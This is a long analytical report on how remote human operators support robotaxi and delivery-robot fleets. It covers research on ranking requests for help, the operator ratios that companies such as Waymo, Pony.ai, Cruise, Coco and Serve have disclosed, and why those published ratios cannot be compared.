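Operators can also miss the advice. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that advises one person searching for victims with several drones. In an early trial, the drones' alerts and the agent's advice appeared in separate tabs. Operators felt pressed to answer the drones and often missed important advice, so Barr and colleagues put the alerts and advice in one list, in different colours. The final version of the agent significantly improved performance.

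Barr and colleagues also criticised the earlier search-and-rescue agent for predicting the results of an action as if robots never broke down or needed help. Their own agent learned from a few recordings of real operators and many slightly varied copies generated by software.

### A priority score for every robot

Looking ahead takes much more computing as the fleet grows, because the software has to consider every combination of robots and operators. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021), Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues avoided this by scoring each robot separately. They treated the fleet as a "restless bandit" problem, named after the slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that a gambler chooses between. The problem is "restless" because a robot's situation can change even when nobody is helping it.

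The score is called the Whittle index. Suppose the company charged a fee for every minute an operator spent helping a robot. With no fee, almost any robot in difficulty would be worth helping, but as the fee rose, fewer would be. A robot's score is the fee at which helping it and leaving it alone are equally good. If three operators are available, they help the three robots with the highest scores, provided those scores are above zero.

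Unlike a queue, this method can send an operator to a robot that has not yet failed. A delivery robot about to enter a place where it often gets stuck may have a higher score than one already stuck somewhere harmless. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (2022) describes robots that can finish their tasks without help, so the scheduler may leave some of them alone.

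Dahiya and colleagues simulated up to 25 robots crossing a city. With up to four robots and two operators, the best possible choice could be calculated, and their method did at most 13% worse. In larger cases it beat three simpler approaches, the worst of which sent operators to stuck robots at random. With nine robots and three operators, comparing the scores took less than two millionths of a second, while looking two steps ahead, as one of the warehouse agents did, took about a minute.

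The method assumes that the company knows how likely each robot is to fail at each point, with and without help. It also assumes that robots don't affect each other, which is often false in a surge. If one stopped robotaxi blocks three others, freeing it helps all four, but its score counts only its own delay.

Costs rose with the number of robots per operator under every method that Dahiya and colleagues tested, so better ranking reduces the harm from a high ratio but does not remove it.

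### Fleets that learn from each intervention

In all these methods, an operator's help solves one robot's problem once. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied fleets in which each intervention also trains the software that all the robots share. An earlier system had learned how a person chose among four robots, then used what it had learned to help the person supervise 12. Hoque and colleagues extended the idea to many robots and many people, and called it interactive fleet learning.

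Their allocation rule repeats the same steps at short intervals:

1. The software gives every robot a priority score and sorts the fleet by it.
2. A person who has just started helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, so that people don't keep switching.
3. After that, the person stays only if the robot still has high priority.
4. Anyone who is free goes to the robot with the highest score that has no helper.
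5. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free.

The best-performing version put stuck robots first, then robots whose software had low confidence in its next action, then robots likely to get stuck soon. The exception was at the start of training, when it left stuck robots idle so that people could spend their time showing the others what to do. Leaving robots idle works in a simulation, but a robotaxi company can't leave stuck cars in the road while it trains the rest.

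Hoque and colleagues measured success by the return on human effort:

return on human effort = (people / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

The reward is the number of completed tasks, and the 1 prevents division by zero. Suppose ten people help 100 robots, which complete 2,000 tasks with 199 units of human time. The return is 0.1 × 2,000 / (1 + 199) = 1. If the robots then complete another 2,000 tasks with only 99 units of human time, the return is 2. Despite this improvement, the number of robots per operator would stay at ten unless the company also changed its staffing.

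In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, the best version achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. But the supervisors were also software, and could switch between robots instantly with perfect knowledge of each one. When two people remotely helped four real robot arms push blocks, the best version did only slightly better than the alternatives. One likely reason is that people often chose arbitrarily between two equally good pushes. The software's choice then seemed uncertain, although either push would have worked without help.

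Later work has taken up the idea. *HECTOR* (2026) lists interactive fleet learning among the current ways to supervise fleets, but warns that many such systems give operators little support for checking and changing plans during a mission. Operators may then have to fall back on teleoperation, which is hard to scale. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which studies learning across 96 robots, includes a method that pools human takeovers from several robots. The method trains the shared software only on actions a person supplied and discards the first moments of each takeover.

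In that method, a person watches the robots and decides when to take over. This may improve the software, but during training it has the same limits as continuous monitoring. Fleet-DAgger avoids those limits by having software choose which robots need attention.

Motional does something similar with its robotaxis. According to its reply to Markey, path plans that its agents have reviewed can become training data for the whole fleet, which the company hopes will reduce requests. If this works, a request that takes longer to answer may be worth answering first, because the answer could prevent many later ones.

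### Models that could answer first

A vision-language model, which is software that processes images and text together, could use a robotaxi's camera images to answer a request for help before a human agent does, or to mark the request as urgent. Recent research describes more modest uses, in which a person still helps.

*Image Segmentation with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of uses in transport, describes a remote operator who sees a three-dimensional picture of the scene and gives instructions by speaking and pointing. The model would link "go around the van" to the right object on the car's map. This might help the operator handle each request faster, but it wouldn't reduce the number of requests.

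*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a related model that also produces movements. The system moved a robot towards objects by itself, then prompted the user to step in when the robot had to touch something, because such models tend to fail there. It succeeded more often than the model alone and demanded less effort than teleoperation. The work is divided by type, with the software taking the steps it is usually good at and a person doing the rest.

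A model that answered robotaxis' questions directly would be riskier. In Austin, an agent wrongly answered a question about a school bus. A model that misread the bus's signals might give the same wrong answer to every car that sent it a similar picture.

### How companies assign requests

Companies already use software to assign requests. Waymo's software matches requests to agents' certificates and reassigns the work if an agent logs out or a whole centre fails. Tesla's operators can see the queue but can't choose a car from it. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, they connect only when internal software assigns them. Aurora may leave some of the choice to its remote staff, since it lists the ability to prioritise as a skill they need.

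These rules determine who may answer a request, but not necessarily which request goes first. Waymo's cars usually resolve the problem themselves before an agent answers. This is almost the opposite of balking, because the car sends a request before it is clear whether it needs help. Until the problem is resolved, that request may take an agent's attention from a car that really is stuck.

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo told a March 2026 city hearing that it was creating a "triage-type" system for prioritising operational problems, according to SFCTA. Triage means ranking requests by urgency or value to decide which to serve first, later or not at all. Waymo has not explained, for example, how it would rank a car blocking an ambulance against one with a frightened passenger, or whether the system also covers calls from emergency services.

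### When the ranking is wrong

One bad estimate can cancel most of the gain from ranking. Suppose the software in the three-car example fails to detect the traffic behind the junction car and counts one person held up instead of ten. The car's score drops from 2.5 to 0.25, so the operator helps it last. The total delay is 292 person-minutes, almost as long as the 306 under first come, first served.

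In a busy queue, new requests could keep overtaking that car. A company can limit the delay by raising a request's priority the longer it waits. This does not help a robot whose software wrongly reports that all is well, because it may never enter the queue. Under Fleet-DAgger's rule, that robot could have a score of zero and get no help even when operators are idle.

Operators might catch some of these mistakes if they could see the whole fleet and had time to look, but they may also rely too much on the alerts they receive. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe an experiment by Chien and colleagues in which robots reported their own faults in a log. People with six robots did no better than people with three, and some did significantly worse. The log showed them what was wrong but didn't make them deal with the most important fault first. They used their attention poorly and had less left for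 urgent problems.

Working through tasks in a poor sequence can also do harm. While collecting data for their warehouse agent, Rosenfeld and colleagues gave 30 students a simple version that recommended tasks first come, first served. The students filled fewer than eight orders on average, compared with more than 20 in all the later tests. But the 30 students also earned money for each recommendation they followed, and many of the later participants had practised the task before, so the task sequence can't explain the whole difference.

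RoboLeader, another software assistant, passed a person's instructions on to a team of robots. Missions generally finished faster with it, but teams of eight robots still did worse than teams of four.

### Fewer requests, but harder ones

Reordering requests doesn't change the total amount of work. Balking, better driving software and models that answer questions can reduce it, but they tend to remove the easiest requests first, as happened with requests about stationary obstacles at Motional.

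Suppose that 80 of the hypothetical fleet's 100 hourly requests take one minute each and the other 20 take six minutes each. The average is two minutes, as before. If a model handled all 80 one-minute requests correctly, operators would receive 80% fewer requests, but their work would fall only 40%, from 200 minutes an hour to 120. Their average handling time would triple to six minutes.

The company might then cut its five operators to three, who would still be busy 67% of the time. But by the Erlang C formula, the mean wait would rise from 24 seconds to about 2 minutes 40 seconds, because each operator would take longer to become free. With four operators, it would be about 31 seconds. So if the company wanted to keep waits nearly as short, removing four fifths of the requests would save only about one operator in five, raising the ratio from 20 robots per operator to 25.

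## What ratios do robotaxi companies report?

Figures for robotaxis range from about 15 to 43 robots per operator, but few companies publish their ratio. Cruise, once General Motors' robotaxi company, reported 15 to 20 in 2023, and Pony.ai reached 20 in early 2025. Waymo treats its ratio as confidential, but its staffing in February 2026 implies about 43.

### Waymo

Waymo said on 17 February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance agents were working worldwide at any one time. Its fleet had 3,000 cars, or about 43 per agent. The ratio was calculated by outsiders, such as The AV Market Strategist, a publication quoted by Human Progress.

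Waymo did not publish the ratio. On the same day, Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, told Markey that operator-to-vehicle ratios were confidential because they could show competitors how Waymo plans to grow. But his letter included both numbers needed to calculate one. Waymo may have wanted to protect more detailed ratios, since it plans its staffing by city and time of day.

The average also combines agents who do different jobs. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and half in the United States, and the team that deals with collisions and the police is entirely in the United States. If the agents on duty are split the same way, about 35 are in the United States at any time, and only some of them are on that team. Each team member on duty would therefore cover more than 85 cars. That may be enough staff to handle unrelated collisions in different cities, but probably not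 an emergency that affects many cars at once.

Waymo's other figures limit how much help its cars could get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provided about 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend an average of at most 1 minute 46 seconds per ride, including time spent on any problems the car had on its way to the passenger. If they were busy 70% of the time, the limit would be 74 seconds.

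Waymo published the staffing figure in February, almost ten months ago, when it served six cities. It served 15 by August. Wong, writing after the May holiday, still used the February figures. McNamara expected requests per mile to keep falling and staffing to change accordingly, which would raise the ratio. Expanding to new cities could lower it for a while, because the cars encounter unfamiliar situations there.

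### Pony.ai

According to The AV Market Strategist, Pony.ai told investors in early 2025 that it had reached 20 vehicles per remote operator and aimed for 30 by the end of the year. In November, its chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, said on the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that the company was "on track to reach 1:30 by year-end" because its software could recognise more complex situations.

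It is unclear whether Pony.ai met the target. In March 2026, on the *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Lou said in prepared remarks that remote assistants were becoming more efficient, but gave no ratio. In August, on the *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Lou said the ratio of vehicles to staff had "improved significantly" for remote assistance and ground support, but again gave no number. This is surprising because the company's finance chief, Leo Wang, argued in March that driverless fleets should be judged by their size and their remote assistance ratio, as Longport reported.

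Lou gave another number in August, saying that Pony.ai needs only three people per 100 robotaxis for daily operations. These three are probably depot staff, because Lou was comparing them with taxi drivers, who clean, charge and maintain their own cars, and had just described how robotaxis find chargers and park themselves. Their ratio of 33 cars per person is therefore probably not comparable with the remote assistance target of 30, despite the similar numbers. An analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu noted in November that public information does not show whether the three include remote assistants. If they don't, 100 cars would also need three or four remote assistants on duty, even at 30 cars each.

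The number of assistants Pony.ai needs has probably grown quickly. Its fleet rose from just over 900 cars in November 2025 to 2,768 at the end of September 2026, according to its results filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). If all those cars were in service, Pony.ai would need about 138 assistants on duty with 20 cars per assistant, or 92 with 30.

New assistants also take a long time to train. Wong says they have about a month of training and then typically work for six months under an experienced colleague's one-on-one supervision. A company that triples its fleet in less than a year therefore has to hire well in advance, or its ratio may rise simply because it has too few trained people.

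Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, said on the *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that the company plans to have its assistants, who guide its cars but never control them, support its driverless light trucks too. Sharing staff should make better use of their time, but it will also make it harder to work out how many robotaxis each person supports.

### Baidu and WeRide

Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to The AV Market Strategist. They have since loosened the rule, and Chinese companies have been assigning more vehicles to each operator.

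A ratio for Baidu would mean something different from Waymo's. Baidu's operators in Wuhan drive a car remotely when it needs help, as Smith described, so they can't help another car until the drive ends. If the average car needed remote driving for 2% of its time in service, one operator could cover at most 50 cars. At 5%, the limit would be 20. Neither limit leaves spare time for overlapping requests.

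WeRide, another Chinese robotaxi company, had more than 1,800 robotaxis by 31 July 2026, according to Huxiu. A fleet of 1,800 would need 600 operators on duty if each supervised three cars, but only 60 if each supervised 30. WeRide does business in 13 countries, so differences in language and local rules may prevent it from pooling all its operators.

### Cruise

Cruise disclosed more about its remote assistance than Waymo has. The disclosures came in November 2023, a few weeks after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and the company stopped its driverless service. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. A spokesperson told CNBC that there was roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Cruise also said that its cars started a session with an assistant every four to five miles, and that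 assistants answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds.

By these figures, an assistant would have been busy between 30% of the time, with 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time, and 80%, with 20 cars that each need it 4% of the time. The midpoints of both ranges give about 52%, which fits the quick answers, because a pool of assistants who are busy half the time can usually take a request immediately.

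Cruise's cars also needed help for about as much of the time as the robots in the hypothetical fleet, where each robot makes one two-minute request an hour (3.3% of its time). But Cruise's requests were probably shorter and more frequent. At an average speed of 10 mph, a car would have requested help about every 27 minutes, for about 50 seconds each time.

The New York Times reported that month that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every car. The two figures can both be right, because the newspaper counted the whole operations staff, while the spokesperson counted only remote assistants. Cruise could have one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and still have more operations workers than cars. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

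### Companies that gave no ratio

Markey asked all seven companies for their policies on operator-to-vehicle ratios. Only Waymo said how many operators it had on duty. Tesla, Zoox, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Aurora gave neither a ratio nor a number of operators.

Some companies gave reasons for withholding the information. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, wrote that competitors could use it, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Nuro, which develops self-driving software, warned that details could create security risks. Aurora offered to brief Markey's staff privately. Motional and Zoox described their operators' work but did not mention a ratio.

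| Company | Operators' job | Location | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Assistance, with slow remote driving as a last resort | Austin, with Palo Alto as backup | 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
| Zoox | Assistance | Several US centres | Tracks how busy operators are |
| May Mobility | Assistance | Ann Arbor, Michigan | A 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Assistance | Las Vegas | About 60 days of training |
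| Nuro | Assistance | US centres | Can review every interaction |
| Aurora (trucks) | Assistance | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Staffed day and night |

Some of these companies collect the data they would need to calculate a ratio. Motional evaluates its agents partly on how long they take to connect to a car and resolve its request. Zoox monitors utilisation in real time.

It is not entirely clear from Zoox's description whether people watch its cars continuously. Christopher Nalevanko, its general counsel, wrote that the remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but also that operators are not involved until a car requests help. Mostly automatic monitoring need not affect the ratio, but a person who has to watch cars continuously can cover far fewer of them.

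A small company may also have a low ratio for reasons unrelated to its software. May Mobility told Markey that it employed a "relatively small number" of agents. Suppose a company has ten vehicles and always keeps two people on duty so that one can take a break. Its ratio is five vehicles per person, even if the vehicles rarely request help. As the fleet grows, the same two people can cover more vehicles, so the ratio rises even if the software doesn't improve.

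The public figures for trucks are even less informative. Aurora's remote specialists can advise a truck but not drive it, and Gerardo Interiano, who wrote the company's reply, said only that how often they get involved "varies". Pony.ai has tested "1+N" platoons, in which driverless trucks follow a lead truck. Here N is the number of trucks following the leader, not the number that one remote operator supports.

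### Are the ratios rising?

The table lists the published figures in order of date.

| Company and date | Robots per operator | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | 15–20 | Achieved before the service stopped, according to the company | Spokesperson's statement to CNBC |
| Pony.ai, early 2025 | 20 | Achieved, according to the company | Earnings call, reported by The AV Market Strategist |
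| Pony.ai, November 2025 | 30 by the end of the year | Target | Earnings call |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | Outsiders' calculation from company figures | Company announcement |
| Pony.ai, August 2026 | 33 cars per person | Stated by the company, but probably for depot staff | Earnings call |

The ratios for remote assistance rise from 15–20 to about 43 in a little over two years, but they come from three companies with different cars, cities and staff, so they don't show that any one company doubled its ratio. Pony.ai is the only company in the table with ratios for two dates, and the later one is a target. The company said in August 2026 that its ratio had improved, which suggests that the rise continued, but it didn't say by how much.

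Wong reports a lower estimate from Goldman Sachs, which currently puts the ratio at about six vehicles per remote worker, though it may be counting everyone employed and not just those on duty.

Waymo's ratio rules out continuous remote driving, since 70 people can't drive thousands of cars at once. The AV Market Strategist concludes from Waymo's figures that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without requesting human input. But the ratio doesn't show that requests are rare, because agents can handle a large number of short ones.

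If Waymo's cars had sent requests as often as Cruise's did, once every four and a half miles, their 4 million miles a week would have produced about 890,000 requests. Seventy agents, each busy 70% of the time, could have handled them all if each request took about 33 seconds. Waymo's real request rate may be far lower, but its ratio of agents to cars isn't enough to prove that.

A larger fleet also raises the ratio because its robots share a larger pool of operators. With robots like those in the hypothetical fleet and the same one-in-three chance of waiting, a company could have about 23 robots per operator in a fleet of 300 and about 26 in a fleet of 1,000. That is an increase of about 13%, compared with the 50% increase Pony.ai targeted for 2025.

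Growth could therefore explain part of such a rise, but probably not most of it. The rest would have to come from fewer or shorter requests, busier operators or longer waits. Better software reduces the number of requests, as Lou suggested, but a company can also raise its ratio by letting its cars wait longer. To tell these causes apart, outsiders would need the request rate, handling time and waiting time for the same period as the ratio.

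## What ratios do delivery-robot companies report?

Delivery-robot companies publish even less about their ratios than robotaxi companies do. Baemin, a South Korean food-delivery service, seems to be the only one that has reported a change over time. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Baemin's operators in Seoul each supervised two or three robots at first and can supervise more than 20 after two years of service. Coco Robotics, an American company, has named ten robots per operator as a goal. Its rival Serve Robotics states in its annual report for 2025 only that one supervisor can oversee "multiple deliveries" at once. Starship Technologies, which has more than 3,000 robots, does not appear to have published a ratio.

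### How a delivery robot differs from a robotaxi

A typical delivery robot is a lidded box on wheels that carries food or groceries along the pavement. It is light and slow, so it can usually stop without putting anybody in danger. Serve's newest robots have a top speed of 11 mph, and mechanical brakes stop them if the power or the computer fails. If a remote supervisor steers one towards an obstacle by mistake, its software should override the command and stop the robot. Operators also don't have to spend time reassuring passengers, because the robots carry none.

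A slow robot can still get in people's way, especially if it blocks a ramp that a wheelchair user needs. A widely viewed video showed a robot in Los Angeles repeatedly bumping into a man's mobility scooter. According to Rojas, Serve said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely, and that software meant to make it give way to pedestrians had instead made it obstruct the man.

Passers-by sometimes do the operator's work. Rojas cites a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a robot that was stuck. Ratios of robots per operator don't include this help.

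Serve also owns Moxi, a hospital robot that rides lifts and uses badge readers to enter secured areas.

When a delivery robot has to wait for an operator, the main harm is often a late meal. In *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, an interview by Asplund apparently from 2025, Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, said that hot food has to arrive within a window of 15 or 20 minutes. A robot that waits five minutes for an operator may therefore ruin the order even if it is safe while it waits.

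### From three robots per operator to 20

At Baemin, remote interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of the original number, which is roughly enough to explain the higher ratio. An operator with two or three robots can spend 20 to 30 minutes an hour on each. If each robot needed only an eighth of that time, or 2.5 to 3.75 minutes, one operator could supervise 16 to 24 robots.

This suggests that the average intervention did not get much longer, even though better software tends to remove the easiest requests for help first. But the estimate assumes that operators are about as busy as before and that each robot makes about as many deliveries an hour.

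Baemin's robots also covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. If a person drove them for the other 0.8%, and the operator's workload depended only on distance, one operator could handle 125 robots. The real number is much lower, probably because operators spend most of their time on robots that are standing still. A robot that waits at a crossing while an operator checks the traffic takes up the operator's time without covering any distance.

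An operator supervising 20 robots has three minutes an hour for each. A robot travelling at 5 km/h for the whole hour would need a person to drive it for 40 metres, which takes about half a minute. That leaves about two and a half minutes for understanding the scene and waiting for a gap in the traffic, with some time to spare.

These are the company's own figures, which Rojas takes from The Korea Times. They are still more informative than a ratio alone, because they include the change in interventions that made the new ratio possible.

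### Starting with a driver

Coco launched in 2020 with robots that people drove remotely. Rash told Auto Futures that earlier companies had spent years and billions of dollars on self-driving research without any major deployments. Coco decided to start delivering immediately and use its growing fleet to train software that could take over more of the driving.

Coco's operators, like those who drive trucks remotely, are free whenever their vehicle is waiting. Rash told Asplund that customers take about three minutes on average to collect an order, and sometimes 10 or 15. Coco's software switches operators to other robots during these waits, even to robots in other countries. If each robot drove for 20 minutes of every half-hour and waited for the other ten, two operators could drive three robots, provided no two waits overlapped. Working across countries probably helps too, since dinner time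 in Helsinki, one of Coco's cities, is morning in Los Angeles.

When the delivery platform DoorDash began using Coco's robots in Los Angeles and Chicago in April 2025, Coco's pilots still watched the camera feeds and took control in places such as busy junctions and construction zones (Buntz, 2025, *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery*).

Rash expected to give each operator ten robots once the robots needed help much less often. But while an operator helps one robot, any others that need help have to wait. If an operator spends five minutes on one robot, and each of the other nine needs help about once every ten minutes, about four of them will stop and wait during that time. Pooling operators would prevent most of these delays, but only if another operator is free.

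In February 2026, Coco Robotics (2026) announced a new robot, Coco 2, which it described as a shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". Coco probably still needs operators, since Rash had told Asplund that there would always be some. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* (Jones, 2026) reported that the new robot runs by itself instead of relying on remote drivers, but gave no ratio.

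Coco 2 can also use streets and bike lanes, where it travels at up to 13 mph. Stopping is less safe there than on the sidewalk, so operators may have to respond faster. If so, Coco would need more spare staff for the same number of requests, which would offset part of the gain from better software.

### Starting with autonomy

Starship and Serve began with robots that travel by themselves and people who handle exceptions. An older Starship Technologies job advert, *Robot Operator at Starship*, said the company was "striving to be 99% autonomous" and passed difficult decisions to its operators. By 2026, its robots worked "without active human supervision", according to Rocking Robots' *Starship robots perform 10 million autonomous deliveries*. Starship still has remote staff, and it advertised for someone to lead them in a job listing titled *Director of Global Remote Operations*. The number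 of robots per operator has probably risen, but no public figure shows by how much.

The number of robots per operator at Starship might also fall for a while. Starship Technologies (2026) announced in June that it would close its American campus services and concentrate on delivering groceries and hot food in cities. Rash, who runs a competitor, thinks campuses are easy for robots. If that is right, Starship's robots may need more help per trip in cities.

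Serve announced in January 2022 that its new robots could travel in certain environments without a supervisor overseeing their movement. Its supervisors receive video from the fleet and help when a robot reaches a crossing or can't get past something. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* notes that Serve hasn't disclosed how often supervisors help or how many robots each one covers.

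The ratio can't be calculated from Serve's headcount either. At the end of 2025, the company had about 2,000 delivery robots and 380 employees, 49% of whom worked in operations, or about 11 robots per operations employee. But the operations staff presumably include depot workers, they don't all work at the same time, and outside companies do some of the remote piloting.

In December 2026, Serve introduced driving software that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. According to Rojas, it cut supervisor interventions by a third and made the robots more than 50% faster in difficult, crowded places. If Serve counts interventions per hour and each one takes as long as before, each supervisor could cover 50% more robots.

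If it counts them per mile, the gain could be much smaller. A robot that travels 50% faster covers 50% more ground in an hour, so in crowded places it would need help about as often per hour as before (two thirds × 1.5 = 1). The supervisor couldn't take on more robots, although each robot might make more deliveries.

A company's ratio can also rise when orders are scarce, because a robot waiting for an order doesn't have to cross any roads and a supervisor can cover more robots. Serve Robotics' *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records that deliveries through Uber fell in the second quarter, after 17 quarters of growth, because the robots were getting less work than expected.

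### Operators abroad and staff on the ground

Some delivery robots have had operators in other countries for years. Moss (2018) reported that Kiwi Campus, the company behind the Kiwibot, had operators in Bogotá who monitored its California robots in real time and dealt with problems. No later ratio for Kiwibot seems to be public. The outside companies that pilot Serve's robots also have centres abroad. Serve's annual report lists power failures and longer signal delays among the risks, and delay matters more when an operator is steering a robot than when answering a question about it.

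Remote operators can help a robot in any city, but a robot with a flat battery needs somebody nearby. In August 2026, Serve had 2,000 robots in more than 40 cities, or fewer than 50 per city on average. Rojas gives 150 cities in December, perhaps because of a different way of counting. Either way, a fleet this spread out could have many robots per remote supervisor and still need many local workers.

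### Road crossings

A delivery robot can usually stop and wait safely, for example at the kerb. The clearest exception is when it is in the middle of a road. Serve therefore programs its robots to cross only at controlled junctions when the pedestrian signal shows "walk", and its supervisors can help them across.

Road crossings could create a lot of work for operators. Starship's robots have travelled more than 22 million kilometres and crossed about 200 million roads, or one every 110 metres on average. They now make more than 125,000 crossings a day.

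If an operator had to watch every crossing for 30 seconds, the crossings would take about 1,040 hours of operator time a day. If the robots worked 12 hours a day, that would keep 87 operators busy at once. With 3,000 robots, each operator could cover at most about 35, with no other work or free time. If only one crossing in 100 needed a person, the work would keep less than one operator busy. Starship's claim that its robots work without active supervision suggests it is much closer to the second case.

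This makes permit conditions important. If a permit required a person to watch every crossing, Starship's ratio could not exceed 35 under the assumptions above, however good its software became. According to Serve, more than 25 American states and a number of cities have laws that explicitly allow delivery robots, while some places have banned or restricted them after incidents involving disabled people. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* mentions regulatory approval in eight countries.

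## Why can the published ratios not be compared?

Waymo's figures for February 2026 give 43 vehicles per remote agent, about 10 vehicles per employee or 34 trips per agent-hour, depending on what is counted. Companies choose differently and rarely explain their choice. Two companies with identical operations could report 20 and five vehicles per person if the first counts operators on duty and the second counts every operator it employs. Figures for how often robots need help are even harder to compare, because several events can count as an intervention.

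### One fleet, many ratios

The ratio of 43 comes from dividing Waymo's 3,000 vehicles by its 70 agents on duty. The 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, including any that are charging, parked or waiting for repairs. Waymo's reply to Markey doesn't give the number on the road at once, but its figure of 4 million miles a week allows a rough estimate. If the cars average 15 mph, that distance takes about 267,000 hours. A week has 168 hours, so on average about 1,590 cars are driving at any moment, or 23 per agent.

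Many of those cars are empty. The California State Assembly's hearing background paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), reports that Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025 and carried passengers for 32.3 million of them, or 53%. At that share, about 830 cars are carrying passengers at any moment, or 12 per agent.

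The number of people can also be counted in two ways, as seats or as employees. At 40 hours a week per person, each seat filled around the clock needs 168 / 40 = 4.2 full-time staff. Waymo's 70 seats would therefore need 294 employees, which gives about 10 vehicles per employee.

Accounting for breaks raises the number of vehicles per agent. May Mobility's agents typically do 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work in a shift of 8 hours and 15 minutes. If Waymo's 70 agents took similar breaks, and the 70 included people on a break, only about 59 would be at their desks at any moment, with 51 vehicles each.

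| Vehicles counted | People counted | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | Agents at their desks | 51 |
| Whole fleet | Agents on duty | 43 |
| Cars driving | Agents on duty | 23 |
| Cars carrying passengers | Agents on duty | 12 |
| Whole fleet | Agents employed | 10 |
| Cars carrying passengers | Agents employed | 3 |

Working hours differ between companies too. Tesla's operators do 7.5 hours of active work per shift, so at five shifts a week, staffing one seat around the clock would take about 4.5 people. With May Mobility's hours, it would take 4.9. Holidays, sickness and training add to both numbers.

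If Goldman Sachs's estimate of six vehicles per remote worker counts everyone employed, it corresponds to about 25 vehicles per operator on duty.

### Which jobs count?

Waymo's figure of 70 agents includes the emergency team, but it is unclear from the letter whether it also includes team leads and supervisors. If a company had one supervisor for every ten agents, counting the supervisors would lower its number of robots per person by 9%.

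Some companies' operators also handle customer support, while others' don't. Tesla's operators talk to riders who ask for help. Motional's agents can't see or hear inside the car, so somebody else has to deal with passengers. A ratio for Tesla would therefore include some customer support work that a ratio for Motional would leave out.

New duties can change a ratio even if the robots stay the same. Since July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to staff a telephone line for emergency services and have remote staff answer within 30 seconds. Suppose a company with 500 cars and 20 operators on duty adds four people to take these calls. It could report 25 cars per operator or about 21, depending on whether it counts the four as operators.

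Job titles don't show what work operators do. Motional told Markey that it does not use "remote assistance operators", then described agents who approve plans and suggest paths, much like those at other companies. Zoox calls its operators "TeleGuidance tacticians".

### Trips and miles per agent-hour

Measuring output avoids the problem of parked cars. Waymo's cars make 400,000 trips a week, and its agents work 11,760 hours:

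400,000 trips / 11,760 agent-hours = 34 trips per agent-hour

The same calculation gives about 340 miles per agent-hour. Companies can rank differently on these two measures. A company with trips half as long as Waymo's might complete more trips per agent-hour but cover fewer miles. A trucking company would probably rank high on miles and low on trips.

Neither measure shows how often agents help. During those 34 trips, the cars might have sent two requests or 200.

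### What is an intervention?

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote to the companies asking how often remote assistance sessions took place and what share of them changed the vehicle's driving plan. Cars like Waymo's often resolve a question before anyone replies, so the number of requests that an agent answers is a third figure, between the number of sessions and the number that changed the plan.

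Suppose a fleet drives 1,000 miles and sends 100 requests. The cars resolve 80 of them before an agent replies. Agents answer the other 20, approving the car's plan in 15 cases and changing it in five. The company could accurately report one intervention every 10 miles, every 50 miles or every 200 miles.

The number of answered requests is the most useful of the three for staffing, as long as the company also records any time agents spend on requests that lapse. The number of changed plans can greatly understate how much the cars depend on people. A Motional car that stops and requests approval for its plan may not move until an agent approves, even though the plan doesn't change. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars also waited at dark signals for a simple confirmation.

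In the Austin school-bus case, the agent only answered a factual question and didn't suggest a path, but the car then passed the bus. Companies might disagree on whether to count this as a changed plan.

### Disengagement reports

California's disengagement reports used to be the best-known public record of human intervention, but they didn't count ordinary remote assistance. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report each time a test vehicle left autonomous mode because its technology failed or because safety required it. A car stays in autonomous mode when a remote assistant answers a question.

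The reports also covered only vehicles with testing permits. Waymo's paid service runs under a deployment permit, so its disengagements were left out. California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test* (2026) announced the last set of reports in February. That set covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

Markey's letter to Waymo gives an example of the confusion this caused. Waymo reported 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. A former remote operator reportedly said in 2021 that the job involved "disengaging" the driving system and intervening about 30 times a day. Markey calls the reason for the discrepancy unclear. The operator was most likely describing remote assistance, which Waymo didn't have to report, but the word "disengaging" leaves some doubt.

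The DMV abolished the reports in April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), it explained that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies now report total miles, system failures that make a test driver take over, and "immobilisations". Those with testing permits also report hard braking.

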